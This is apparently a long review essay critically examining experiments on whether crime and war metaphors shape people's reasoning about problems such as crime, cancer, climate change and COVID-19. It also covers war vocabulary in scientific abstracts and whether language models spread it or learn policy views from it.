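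In a later experiment, reported in *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare gave 988 people short texts on ten issues. For crime, people chose between the same two policies as before. When the policies were described in plain language, 59.0% of those who read the virus version chose education reform, compared with 51.9% of those who read the beast version. Only about 110 people read each version, so this 7-point gap, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. Together, the two experiments suggest a gap of about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The laboratory that first reported the effect ran both experiments.

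### Is "problem" a neutral word?

Steen and colleagues added a version with the sentence "Crime is a problem" to measure each metaphor's effect separately, and they expected its readers to fall between the other groups. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reject it as a baseline because no outside standard establishes that "problem" is neutral. They argue that if beast readers and problem readers gave the same answers while virus readers differed, this would not prove that only the virus metaphor had an effect.

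Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked 248 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how severe four descriptions made crime seem and how conventional each description was. "Problem" made crime seem less severe (58) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78) and was much more conventional (88, compared with 33 and 40). "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors in severity (81) but was also more conventional (73). Replacing "beast" with "problem" therefore changes severity and conventionality as well as removing the metaphor, and they conclude that the result is simply a different text.

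The ratings support them on one point. If people who read "beast" had chosen harsher policies than people who read "problem", the cause could have been the word's severity rather than the idea of a predator. Testing "horrific problem", which is severe without being very metaphorical, would help separate the two explanations, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky only collected ratings of it and did not test its effect on policy choices.

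For a practical question, "problem" is a good control. A speechwriter deciding whether to call crime a beast will usually have an ordinary phrase as the alternative, and wants to know whether the choice affects what the audience will support. If the metaphor works partly by making crime seem worse, that is part of its effect. The objection also doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus", since that comparison doesn't involve the control.

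In their reanalysis, Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded the choices of people who had read the beast or virus metaphor, but they reported no recoded figures for people who had read "Crime is a problem". Their article therefore provides no evidence that "beast" produces more support for enforcement than an ordinary description does, even with neighbourhood watch counted as reform.

### A replication in German

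Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment from 2011, in which people read the more vivid text and wrote their own solutions. They translated it into German and gave it to 115 people, nearly all students. Half read a simile ("crime is like a beast") instead of a metaphor, which made no overall difference.

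Open answers avoid the dispute about neighbourhood watch, but some mix enforcement and reform equally and are hard to classify. Of the 57 people who read about a beast, 19 proposed mainly enforcement, 25 mainly reform and 13 an equal mixture. Of the 58 who read about a virus, the numbers were 10, 31 and 17. Christmann and Göhring left out the mixed answers, so enforcement made up 43% of the remaining answers after "beast" and 24% after "virus".

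They reported this as a successful replication, with a *p*-value of 0.034. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. When the researchers split the mixed answers between the two classes, as in 2011, enforcement made up about 45% of answers after "beast" and 32% after "virus", and the difference was no longer significant.

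The 13-point gap is similar in size to the original, so the result is compatible with a real effect, but the sample was too small to confirm it. Christmann and Göhring had planned for an effect of *w* = 0.3, whereas the original percentages correspond to about 0.19. They also had no neutral control, and in a small follow-up survey, German students considered "beast" a less common and less fitting metaphor for crime than "virus".

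FORRT, an organisation for open research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry for the 2011 article by Thibodeau and Boroditsky lists only the German study and records it as successful based on its abstract, which omits the result with the mixed answers included. The entry lists no preregistered replication, in which researchers would fix the coding and analysis before seeing any data. Such a study would be especially useful here because the effect can change direction depending on how one policy is classified.

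### Longer and clearer metaphors

The results may have been weak because a single word is too little. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues (2015), in *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, tested whether more metaphor has more effect. They wrote a short news report in which the mayor of Addison talks about crime, and varied the number of sentences with metaphors from none to four. One experiment, with 354 people, used only virus metaphors, and another, with 361, used only beast metaphors.

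The design corrected several weaknesses of the earlier studies. Reijnierse (2017) explains in *The value of deliberate metaphor* that the team chose words that belong clearly to one metaphor, such as "cure" and "symptom" for the virus or "predatory" and "prey on" for the beast. They rejected "plague", which can refer to a disease or to a swarm of animals. Participants rated the effectiveness of four enforcement and four reform policies, so neither class had more options. Neighbourhood watch was not among them, and 49 other people had confirmed in advance that the eight policies formed two distinct groups.

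The results gave the hypothesis little support. In the beast experiment, ratings of enforcement policies showed a trend in the expected direction, but only after the researchers accounted for political affiliation. In the virus experiment, the trend appeared in ratings of enforcement policies, which do not fit the virus metaphor, and not in ratings of reform policies. The samples were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the experiments could have missed a small one.

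Extending the metaphor into the answer options seems to matter more. In the ten-issue experiment, Thibodeau and colleagues gave some people policies in matching language, such as "Treat the problem" by reforming education or "Attack the problem" by increasing patrols. Others saw the verbs swapped, so education became a way to attack crime and patrols a way to treat it. Across all ten issues, which involved many metaphors besides attack, people chose the congruent solution 54.9% of the time with matching language, 51.3% with plain language and 50.1% with the verbs swapped.

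Matching language therefore raised the gap between the two metaphors from about 3 percentage points to about 10. Shared vocabulary could explain much of this increase, but if it were all that mattered, swapping the verbs should have brought the share of congruent choices clearly below 50%, which did not happen. For crime itself, the choice of verb made less difference, with 55% congruent choices when the verbs matched and 51% when they did not, perhaps because people also speak of attacking a virus.

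## War metaphors for cancer, climate change and pandemics

"Beast" is at best close to a war metaphor. Other researchers have tested war metaphors directly, telling people that cancer is an enemy or that a country is at war with climate change or a virus. Nearly all of the experiments below concern conflict metaphors, and all of them had human readers.

Only three of the twelve studies described here let people choose between solutions or propose their own, as the crime experiments did. The other nine therefore cannot show whether a conflict metaphor favours combative remedies. Reading a war metaphor may make people find a problem more urgent, feel more afraid or become more willing to act without changing their view of what should be done. Someone newly alarmed about climate change could want a carbon tax, nuclear power or higher sea walls.

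### Cancer as an enemy

Much of cancer prevention is restraint, such as drinking less alcohol. In *The war on prevention*, Hauser and Schwarz (2014) expected war metaphors to weaken this kind of prevention because people do not associate restraint with fighting an enemy.

Hauser told Cancer Today that five key words in a paragraph were enough to frame cancer as an enemy, including "hostile" and "enemy uprising" for the cancer cells. Other participants read about cancer as an imbalance or in neutral terms, he told WNYC Studios. In the first of three studies, the enemy metaphor made people less likely to think of self-limiting behaviour. In the other two, it lowered people's intentions to limit such things as alcohol and red meat, and it did not raise their intentions to seek monitoring or treatment. One of the studies had 313 participants, according to Medical Xpress' *War metaphors for cancer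 hurt certain prevention behaviors* (2014).

The pattern suggests that people reasoned from the structure of war. If the enemy text had simply discouraged them, their interest in screening should have dropped too. Restraint also became more appealing when the researchers described it as a way of fighting the enemy, much as matching verbs made policies more popular in the ten-issue experiment by Thibodeau and colleagues. But participants reported their own intentions rather than recommending one health policy over another, and Hauser cautioned that "these are small studies".

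Hauser and Schwarz then tested beliefs about cancer in *The War on Prevention II* (2019), which reports four experiments with 971 Americans recruited online. In two of them, participants read about Susan, a school bus driver whose doctor was going to either "treat her cancer" or "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two, they read about Joe, whose cancer was described as either a battle or a journey. Participants rated how hard the treatment would be, from 1 to 7.

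| Text | Compared with | People | Rating after "battle" | Rating in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | No metaphor | 196 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
| Susan | No metaphor | 341 | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| Joe | Journey | 234 | 6.12 | 5.96 |
| Joe | Journey | 200 | 6.37 | 6.01 |

The battle group gave the higher rating in all four experiments, but only the first and last differences were statistically significant. The combined effect is a Cohen's *d* of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.35), or about a fifth of a point on the scale. For the two Susan experiments alone, which had a control without the metaphor, *d* is about 0.18, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

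Even that comparison does not fully isolate the metaphor's effect. As printed, the battle version also called Susan's tumour "malignant", a word missing from the control. "Invaded" also has a literal medical meaning, since an invasive tumour has spread into surrounding tissue. Some readers may have rated the treatment as harder because they thought Susan was more seriously ill.

The fatalism finding mentioned earlier comes from one of the Joe experiments. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that nobody can escape a cancer they are destined to get. The average was 2.53 after the battle text and 2.24 after the journey text, a *d* of about 0.34. Both groups disagreed on average, but the battle group disagreed less strongly. More people had dropped out of the battle group before this question (19%, compared with 11%). The experiment also had no neutral control, so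 the difference could have arisen because the journey text made people less fatalistic, not because the battle text made them more so.

In the other Joe experiment, Hauser and Schwarz tested whether the battle metaphor helps by making people react faster to a warning sign, as soldiers on watch might, and found that it did not. By the stricter of two criteria, 33% of the battle group and 30% of the journey group would have put off seeing a doctor. In *Cancer as a journey, not a battle*, a 2025 USC interview, Schwarz repeated that battle metaphors had not made healthy people more vigilant, though they do seem to help charities raise money.

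The article's most relevant result for problem solving comes from the fatalism experiment, in which participants also wrote down what America should do about cancer. The battle group was asked how to "win the war on cancer" and the journey group how to "solve the cancer problem", so the question itself repeated the metaphor. Hauser and Schwarz report in one sentence that the metaphor had no effect on the answers. They give no figures and do not describe how they sorted the answers, so it is hard to tell how large an effect they could have missed.

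### A war or a race against climate change

In a 2017 study, the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau compared two metaphors for cutting carbon emissions. According to The Conversation, about 3,000 Americans read a short invented news article that described either a war against climate change, a race against it, or "the issue of climate change". The war version included a question about when Americans would "combat excessive energy use" and a call for the whole country to be "recruited to fight this deadly battle", and it ended with "a war we can't afford to lose". The researchers also varied the deadline, telling some readers that emissions had to fall within 10 years and others within 100.

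People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about a race, and they were more willing to change their behaviour. This held for both deadlines. Readers of the version without a metaphor tended to fall in between, so part of the gap may come from the race metaphor making the problem seem less pressing. The comparison of "beast" with "virus" also leaves unclear how much each metaphor contributes to the difference.

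In a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*, Hinić (2023) left out the race metaphor and compared the war metaphor directly with a neutral "problem" framing. The 310 participants, recruited mainly through Facebook groups, read the article in Croatian. On scales from 1 to 5, perceived urgency averaged 4.2 in both groups, worry averaged 4.1 after the war text and 4.0 after the neutral one, and willingness to change behaviour averaged 3.5 in both. None of the differences was significant, and the deadline had no effect either.

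Most of these readers leaned left and were already convinced that climate change is happening, with an average belief of 4.78 out of 5. Their ratings of urgency had little room to rise. Their willingness to act had more room but did not increase. Still, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.32, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the perceived difficulty of cancer treatment.

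In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) asked whether the war metaphor reaches conservatives, who respond less to most climate messages. They recruited 63 liberal Democrats and 63 conservative Republicans and gave half of each group a war text and half a plain one. Participants answered questions about fear, anger and support for climate action before and after reading. They also completed a test of trait aggression, a lasting tendency towards anger and physical aggression, with items such as "If somebody hits me, I hit back".

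| Measure (range) | War text, before and after | Plain text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fear (8 to 48) | 11.7 → 13.6 | 12.0 → 12.8 |
| Anger (3 to 18) | 5.2 → 4.3 | 4.7 → 3.7 |
| Support for action (7 to 42) | 28.9 → 29.6 | 29.4 → 29.2 |

Fear rose in both groups, but the rise was statistically significant only after the war text, not after the plain one. Gaele and colleagues conclude from this that the war text frightened readers, especially Republicans. However, a direct comparison of the two increases, calculated from their published tests, gives a *p*-value of about 0.25, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the war text caused more fear than an ordinary article about climate change. Anger fell in both groups.

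The result for support is a little stronger. On a scale spanning 35 points, support rose about one point more with the war text than with the plain one (*p* ≈ 0.06). Democrats accounted for most of the increase. Republicans' support hardly changed, even though they were the readers whose fear had risen.

The two texts differed in more than their metaphors. To make the war text more frightening, the researchers added exclamation marks and the sentence "We must keep the enemy away from us!" They kept the target year only in the war text. The war text mentioned the "destruction" of natural resources, while the plain text mentioned their "use". Any of these differences could have raised fear or support.

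The questions about support covered measures including fuel standards, an international agreement on emissions, boycotts of polluting businesses and a smaller personal carbon footprint. The answers could have shown whether a war metaphor raises support for compulsory measures more than for voluntary ones, but the researchers added them into one total. The published effect therefore concerns how much action people wanted, not which kind.

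People may also repeat a metaphor's language in their answers. Niamh Anna O'Dowd, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oslo, showed 500 people real environmental campaigns based on either war or life in the sea. Those who saw the war campaigns used more war language afterwards. Some felt "defenceless" or wrote that they had to fight, while the other group wrote more often of emptiness and death. O'Dowd says it is still unknown whether such campaigns make people more willing to act. Similarly, a language model given a war-themed prompt may write about "fighting" drugs but recommend the same policies as it would without that prompt.

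### COVID-19 as a war

In 2020, many commentators warned that talk of a war on the coronavirus would make citizens accept authoritarian government. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) tested this in Italy that June, just after a lockdown of almost two months. Of the experiments covered here, this one is the closest to the question of problem solving, because it contrasted warlike solutions with alternatives and had a neutral control.

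Each of the 202 participants read six short texts about problems in the pandemic, such as how to distribute a future vaccine, whether to make a tracing app compulsory, and what to do about false news. For 106 participants, each text contained four to six war expressions, and the other 96 read versions without them. Each text was followed by three pairs of opposite options, and participants picked the three options they agreed with most. After the text on false news, for example, the warlike option was to accept a temporary suspension of civil liberties, and its opposite was to insist on protecting them. Other warlike options were to leave decisions to the government alone or to leave the handling of the pandemic to experts.

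Each participant could choose up to 18 warlike options. The war group chose an average of 3.37 and the neutral group 3.04, a difference (*d* of about 0.15) that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). The true difference could plausibly range from about 0.3 fewer warlike options in the war group to 0.9 more.

The scoring may have understated any effect. When people chose both halves of a contradictory pair, the researchers discarded their answers for that text but still summed the rest, so someone who did this twice could score at most 12. The warlike options were also unpopular in both groups, which left little room for the neutral group to score lower.

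Political orientation predicted people's choices much better than the metaphor did. Within the war group, people further to the right chose more warlike options, with a standardised coefficient of 0.38, meaning that a shift of one standard deviation to the right went with a rise of 0.38 standard deviations in the score. The coefficient was 0.20 for the use of social media and independent news channels, which in Italy often spread unchecked stories. The metaphor's effect comes to about 0.07 on the same scale. In the neutral group, neither politics nor the use of these media predicted the choices, but approval of the regional governor did (0.32).

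Panzeri and colleagues infer that the metaphor influenced right-wing readers and users of social media and independent channels. The evidence is better for politics. In a model of both groups together, the gap between the war group and the neutral group widens the further right readers are (*p* = 0.01), as it should if the metaphor influenced right-wing readers selectively. The model retains no comparable difference for users of social media and independent channels, who chose slightly more warlike options whichever text they had read. The researchers also found that the predictors in this model overlapped too much for reliable estimates, and they had treated the whole search for individual differences as exploratory.

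Taken at face value, the joint model implies that the metaphor moved readers at the two ends of the scale in opposite directions. By a rough calculation, it led readers at the far right to choose about two more warlike options and those at the far left to choose about half an option fewer. Left-leaning readers outnumbered right-leaning ones, so a real effect on some readers could have nearly disappeared in the average.

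A second experiment on COVID-19, by Štrkalj Despot and colleagues (2022), compared war, football and dance as metaphors for dealing with the pandemic and also found no overall effect. The groups did not differ in the approaches they proposed for solving the crisis, according to Hinić's summary, even though dance would be a good candidate for suggesting a gentler approach than war.

### Invading trees and furious storms

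Land managers in the American West often remove conifers that spread into grassland and sagebrush. Nay and Brunson (2013), in *A War of Words*, examined whether the public would accept this more readily if the trees were described as "invading". In 2008 they mailed a questionnaire to 2,000 households in the northern Rocky Mountains and received 510 usable replies. The cover letter called the spread of conifers an "invasion", an "encroachment" or an "expansion".

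The word made no detectable difference to how threatening the trees seemed. On a scale from 0 to 4, the threat from Douglas fir averaged 1.72 after "invasion", 1.60 after "encroachment" and 1.67 after "expansion". The word did affect support for the general idea of removing trees. On a scale from −4 to +4, support averaged 1.54 after "invasion", 1.11 after "encroachment" and 0.72 after "expansion". Only the difference between "invasion" and "expansion" was reliable. The item measuring support apparently repeated the word from the cover letter.

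Support for particular methods did not follow the same pattern. Of those who read about an "invasion", 33% would allow controlled fires wherever necessary, compared with 47% after "expansion" and 36% after "encroachment". For cutting trees down, the figures were 31%, 38% and 40%. These differences could be due to chance, but support for both methods was lowest after "invasion", the opposite of what we would expect if the word made people favor harsher measures. People judged each method separately, and both methods destroy trees, so the survey did not offer a choice between a combative solution and a peaceful one. Only about 28% of the households that received the questionnaire replied, and respondents were older and more often male than the region's population.

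Hauser and Fleming (2021), in *Mother Nature's Fury*, studied hurricanes and floods, which their texts presented as attackers without always using the language of war. In one experiment, 363 Americans imagined living in a beach town as a hurricane approached. The text described the hurricane as "poised to strike" after it had "battered" other islands, as "veering towards" the town like a vehicle, or as "predicted to make landfall". People who read the attack version expected more destroyed homes, more deaths and longer power cuts than other readers did. Across three studies with 1,936 people, attack metaphors also made people more inclined to evacuate. The language of attack can therefore encourage precautions that are obvious responses to an attacker, such as fleeing, even though it can discourage others, such as eating less red meat.

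Before these experiments, Hauser and Fleming tested whether ordinary text links antagonists with danger. They used word2vec, a program that represents each word by numbers learned from the words around it, and trained it on Google News articles. Words such as "enemy", "monster" and "beast" were closer to words for danger than to words for safety, with an effect size of 1.35. The effect size was 0.65 for vehicle words and 0.12 for 1,000 random words. A language model trained on similar text could learn the same association without understanding how wars work. That would help to explain a shift in how severe a problem seems, but would not by itself explain a preference for police raids over drug treatment.

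### Personality and politics

In three experiments before the 2010 US midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that violent metaphors raised support for violence against government and its leaders mainly among people with aggressive personalities. Participants read political messages with or without violent metaphors, then said whether they agreed with statements in favour of such violence. The milder version contained phrases such as "I will work hard to get our economy back on track", as Kalmoe recounts on the political science site Good Authority.

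This result, published in 2014, is closer to a choice of solution than a rating of urgency is, because violence is one way to pursue a political aim. But participants did not compare violence with voting or protest, and the messages did not present it as the solution to any particular problem.

Kalmoe (2017) later found that aggressive metaphors made strong partisans with aggressive personalities more inclined to take part in politics, and strong partisans with little aggression less inclined. The overall effect therefore depends on who is in the audience, and it can be zero even when many individuals respond.

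Gaele and colleagues did not find the same role for aggression. Trait aggression did not predict how much the war text changed participants' support for climate action, though the study was small for a test of this kind. More aggressive participants did start with lower support in one of two statistical models. Political party mattered far more than aggression or the metaphor. In the model with the most predictors, Democrats' initial support was about 15 points higher than Republicans', while the war text raised support by about one point.

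Readers' politics do not change the effect in a consistent direction. In the crime experiments, the metaphors influenced Republicans less than others. In Italy, they seem to have influenced right-wing readers more, and in the climate experiment Democrats changed their support. Panzeri and colleagues propose that people accept a metaphor's implications when these fit what they already believe. That would explain the Italian result and perhaps the Democrats' response to the war metaphor for climate change. It fits the crime experiments poorly, because Republicans already favoured enforcement and should have readily accepted the implications of the beast metaphor.

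### Who was asked for a solution?

The table groups the results by outcome. Some studies appear more than once because they measured several outcomes. O'Dowd's finding about vocabulary doesn't fit any of the rows.

| Outcome | Changed with the conflict metaphor | No detectable overall change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, threat or difficulty | Treatment difficulty (Hauser and Schwarz); climate urgency and risk, compared with a race (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau); storm severity (Hauser and Fleming) | Climate urgency (Hinić); threat from trees (Nay and Brunson) |
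| Emotion | Fear, though not clearly more than with a plain text (Gaele and colleagues) | Worry about climate change (Hinić); fear of a hurricane (Hauser and Fleming) |
| Willingness to act or support action | Less restraint to prevent cancer (*The war on prevention*); more climate action, compared with a race (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau); more evacuation (Hauser and Fleming); more tree removal, compared with "expansion" (Nay and Brunson); more support for violence among aggressive people (Kalmoe, 2014) | Seeing a doctor promptly (Hauser and Schwarz); changing behaviour for the climate (Hinić); political participation, which rose or fell with personality (Kalmoe) |
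| Choice or proposal of solutions | None | Cancer policy (Hauser and Schwarz); pandemic measures (Panzeri and colleagues); approaches to COVID-19 (Štrkalj Despot and colleagues) |

The three studies in the last row are too few to rule out an effect. If war metaphors influence choices about as much as "beast" and "virus" did in 2013, *d* would be about 0.24, and an experiment the size of the Italian one would have roughly a 40% chance of detecting it. Panzeri and colleagues also don't describe norming their options. They took the entailments from critics of war rhetoric, who expected it to lead to obedience and a loss of civil liberties. Ordinary readers may associate war with other things, such as mass production of masks or solidarity between neighbours, and the experiment would have missed a shift towards those.

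All three studies also concerned diseases that people had often heard described as wars. Hauser and Schwarz point out that a metaphor in a text will have no visible effect if readers already think in its terms. By June 2020, Italians had heard months of war talk from politicians and newspapers, and reading six neutral texts could hardly have erased it. A war metaphor in a prompt could likewise have little effect on a language model whose training text already describes drugs or cancer as enemies.

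## War vocabulary in scientific writing and its effect on readers

Measuring how often a model's training text describes ordinary problems as wars is hard, because somebody has to decide which words are metaphors. In the largest attempt so far, *War in the Abstract*, Mohapatra, Lydon-Staley and Bassett (2026) counted military words in the abstracts of 21.4 million scientific papers published between January 2010 and August 2025, then tested how 801 Americans reacted to abstracts with and without war wording. The count mostly shows that a group of ambiguous words has become more common. The experiment does concern conflict metaphors, but participants rated texts rather than choosing between solutions.

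### Counting war words

The papers came from OpenAlex, a database covering all disciplines, and PubMed, a biomedical one. The researchers removed OpenAlex records that had a PubMed number so the two sets would not overlap. They searched titles and abstracts for 141 terms, sorted into three tiers by how clearly military they are, and calculated the percentage of papers containing at least one term from each tier.

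| Tier | Terms | Examples | Change per year before 2019 | Change per year after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal military | 51 | war, army, guerrilla | +0.02 points | −0.14 points |
| Combat | 46 | battle, weapon, enemy | +0.05 points | +0.07 points |
| Ambiguous | 44 | attack, strategy, target | +0.37 points | +1.70 points |

The study's main figure, the sum of the three percentages, rose from 34.4% in 2010 to 50.9% in 2025 in OpenAlex, and from 33.2% to 43.8% in PubMed. The rise became steeper in 2019 in all eight groups of disciplines. Literal military terms became 18.6% less common in abstracts over the whole period.

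The 50.9% adds up three tiers of terms, so a paper that mentions a war, a battle and a strategy counts three times. The figure is therefore not the share of papers that use war words. The share with at least one listed term must lie between the figure for the largest tier and the sum of all three. For authors in North America, Europe and Oceania in 2025, that range is 37.2% to 45.2%.

Nearly all of the rise comes from the ambiguous tier. The yearly changes in the table imply that this tier grew by about 13.5 percentage points between 2010 and 2025, while the combat tier grew by less than 1 point. Combat terms became about a third more common, but only rose from roughly 2.5% to 3.5% of papers, and their growth did not detectably speed up after 2019. Mohapatra and colleagues write that metaphor is accelerating, which is true only if the ambiguous words are metaphors.

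### Are the ambiguous words metaphors?

The ambiguous tier includes "resistance", "division", "base" and "intelligence", so a paper on insulin resistance, cell division or artificial intelligence adds to the count. The researchers also converted the text to lower case before searching it, so cAMP, a common signalling molecule in cells, would match "camp".

The other tiers have similar problems. The literal tier contains "general", which matches "in general" and "general anaesthesia", and "wmd", which usually means "weighted mean difference" in medical statistics. The fall in literal terms may therefore have little to do with war. The combat tier contains "invasion", which also describes how tumours spread, and "refugee", which is rarely a metaphor.

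To check for general changes in scientific writing, the researchers also counted a placebo list of 59 ordinary scientific words with similar frequencies, such as "calibration" and "hypothesis". Terms in the ambiguous tier became 54.7% more common, while the placebo words matched to them became only 0.7% more common. Longer abstracts are an unlikely explanation, since they would have raised both figures.

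But the placebo list cannot rule out a change in what scientists study. If more of them work on artificial intelligence, "intelligence" and "deployment" will become more common while "hypothesis" may not. The main figure grew fastest in engineering (55%) and in computer science and mathematics (52%), as we would expect if topics had shifted this way. Growth figures for individual words would help test this explanation, but the researchers do not report them.

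Mohapatra and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to classify each ambiguous word based on the 30 words on either side of it. The model labelled about 69% of the uses as war or military metaphors, and this share stayed fairly steady over the years. The researchers kept the other 31% in their count and report no comparison with human judgements. The model could choose only between "Metaphor" and "Literal". Neither label suits a phrase like "treatment strategy", which is hardly a technical term but does not make most readers think of war.

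The same model rated the military tone of whole abstracts from 0 to 5. In OpenAlex, the average tone rose almost in step with the count of military words (*r* = 0.98). In PubMed, the tone showed no trend and no correlation with the count (*r* = −0.03), although the count rose by 32%. The researchers attributed this to PubMed's weaker trend in military words, but that trend was still strong and steady. A simpler explanation is that many of the added words in biomedical abstracts are technical terms.

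A metaphor can become a technical term. In the microbiology blog post *Metaphors in Biology (Part I)*, Kim (2026) describes trying to avoid the phrase "evolutionary arms race" for viruses and the bacteria they infect. She could not think of an alternative because the whole field uses the phrase. "Arms race" is on the combat list, but a specialist who reads it every day may no longer think of armies.

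Human coders can make such distinctions, though only on a smaller scale. Wicke and Bolognesi (2020), in *Framing COVID-19*, searched tweets for 91 war words and noted that the collection was too large to check every use by hand. Karlberg and Buell (2005), in *Deconstructing the "War of All Against All"*, had human coders skim nearly 63,000 articles from TIME, Newsweek and the Canadian magazine Maclean's. The coders looked for either a plain phrase such as "war on" or "battle of", or several related terms that together evoked a war. They classified articles about real wars and armed forces separately.

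War metaphors such as the "war on drugs" and the "war on crime" framed 15% of the articles, while 11% were about real military matters. Neither share rose or fell consistently between 1981 and 2000. The 15% is somewhat uncertain because the coders read only the first and last three paragraphs of longer articles and counted some coverage of terrorism and the Cold War as metaphorical. It is still a better estimate of how common metaphor frames are than any word list provides. The articles are also about public affairs, and a model is more likely to learn about policy from such writing than from chemistry abstracts.

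Counting the papers that contain at least one militaristic word doesn't show how often each paper uses such words. Janovsky and Larson (2019), in *Does invasive species research use more militaristic language*, found that articles on invasive species were no more likely than other ecology articles to contain militaristic words. Among the articles that did contain them, however, those on invasive species used more.

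The same study found no difference between wartime and peacetime in papers led by authors at American institutions. Mohapatra and colleagues, by contrast, report that the headline figure correlates with the number of armed conflicts worldwide (*r* = 0.77 in OpenAlex and 0.84 in PubMed). This is weak evidence of a connection, since any two quantities that rise over the same 15 years will correlate. The figure for Ukraine rose from 26.3% in 2010 to 71.9% in 2024, but this may be partly because Ukrainian scientists were writing about an actual war.

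### Do language models add the words?

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that language models helped write 53% of biomedical abstracts in 2025, and 68% in December of that year. If models favour conflict words, they could be adding many of them to the scientific literature, which later models would then train on.

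Models cannot have started the rise, because it sped up in 2019 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that models accelerated it, because they found that ambiguous words increased about five times as fast in 2023–2025 as in 2010–2022. However, the earlier period includes the slow years before 2019, so much of this difference may come from the 2019 change. Comparing 2023–2025 with 2019–2022 would be fairer, though the later period has only three yearly figures, and the last is incomplete.

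Comparing countries is a more informative test of whether language models are supplying the war vocabulary. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, models helped with 72% of biomedical papers in 2025 from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% from countries where most are. Use of the ambiguous words accelerated 4.6-fold in the first group and 5.1-fold in the second, although it should have accelerated more in the first if models were supplying them. Use of combat words accelerated 1.8-fold in the first group and not at all in the second, which fits that explanation better. But these words are rare, and the estimate again depends on three years of data.

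Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used a better method for detecting a model's influence. They projected each word's frequency from its trend before ChatGPT and compared the projection with what scientists published. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. They also separated style words from content words, such as "respiratory", which surged during the pandemic because of what scientists were writing about. A similar separation would be useful for "security" or "attack", which can become more common because a field is growing.

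A surge in a word's use does not by itself show that language models caused it. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) therefore also requires that ChatGPT use the word more often in scientific abstracts than people do. Of 50 words that had surged, 21 met this second condition. Mohapatra and colleagues did not test conflict words against either condition.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether language models add conflict words by asking several models to edit abstracts written before 2022 and counting those words before and after. At 1.7 percentage points a year, the ambiguous tier gained about 5 points in the three years after 2022. If researchers used models on 53% of abstracts in every field, and this caused the whole increase, using a model would have to make an abstract about 10 percentage points more likely to contain an ambiguous word.

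*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) used 1,437 control abstracts made with models from three providers, and reports that light polishing alone could not produce the vocabulary found in recent Korean abstracts. A test of conflict words should therefore include both light editing and drafting from scratch by a model.

### From abstracts to a model's advice

Scientific abstracts are a small part of the text used to train language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training data of the language model of the same name, reports that academic documents supplied 13.6% of the text in the main training stage. Most of the rest came from web pages. In the biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, the median abstract had 248 words and the median body text 5,156. At that ratio, abstracts would make up less than 1% of the training text, apart from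 copies on web pages. Training text also includes papers from many years, which dilutes any recent change.

To show that the rise in war vocabulary in scientific writing changes models' advice, researchers would have to find conflict metaphors about policy problems in the training text, because the word "target" in a paper on proteins probably has little effect on a model's advice about drug policy. They would also have to show that models trained on more of these metaphors recommend different solutions.

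*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in models' training data and the stances the models express on eight policy issues. But explicit stances and metaphors often occur together. For example, an article that calls drugs an enemy may also argue for more policing. A correlation between war metaphors in training data and a model's support for policing could therefore come entirely from the arguments. Testing the effect of the metaphors requires training texts that make the same arguments with and without them.

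### How readers reacted

Mohapatra and colleagues prepared 50 short abstracts on chemistry, cybersecurity, ecology, immunology and microbiology. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them by hand. Each abstract had a war version and a neutral control, with phrases such as "combat the disease" in the first and "address the disease" in the second. The 801 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each rated 40 abstracts on scales from 1 to 7, half of them in the war version, for a total of 32,040 trials.

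| Rating | Change with war wording | 95% confidence interval | *d_z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | −0.176 | −0.21 to −0.14 | −0.28 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to let government fund the work | −0.066 | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.12 | 0.002 |
| Policy support | −0.042 | −0.08 to −0.001 | −0.08 | 0.044 |
| Urgency | +0.035 | −0.005 to +0.075 | +0.07 | 0.082 |

War wording made the abstracts seem slightly less credible to readers, by about a sixth of a point. This result is solid and appeared in all five fields and among both men and women. The fall in willingness to fund the work is smaller but also fairly reliable. The result for policy support is doubtful, because a *p*-value of 0.044 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. The rise in urgency was not statistically significant.

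The *d_z* of −0.28 looks larger than it would if each person had read one abstract. It compares each person's average ratings of 20 war versions and 20 neutral ones, and averaging removes much of the noise. Within single fields, where people rated only about four abstracts of each kind, *d_z* ranged from −0.12 to −0.21.

It is also unclear whether the war metaphors themselves put readers off. People may expect plain language from scientists and distrust any colourful wording, and the experiment did not test this with other metaphors, such as sporting ones. Some readers may also have guessed the experiment's purpose. The methods section describes 40 different abstracts per person, but a figure caption suggests that each person read 20 abstracts in both versions, which would have made the manipulation easy to spot. The researchers also excluded 358 of the 1,159 people who finished, for taking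 less than 20 minutes, and do not report results that include them.

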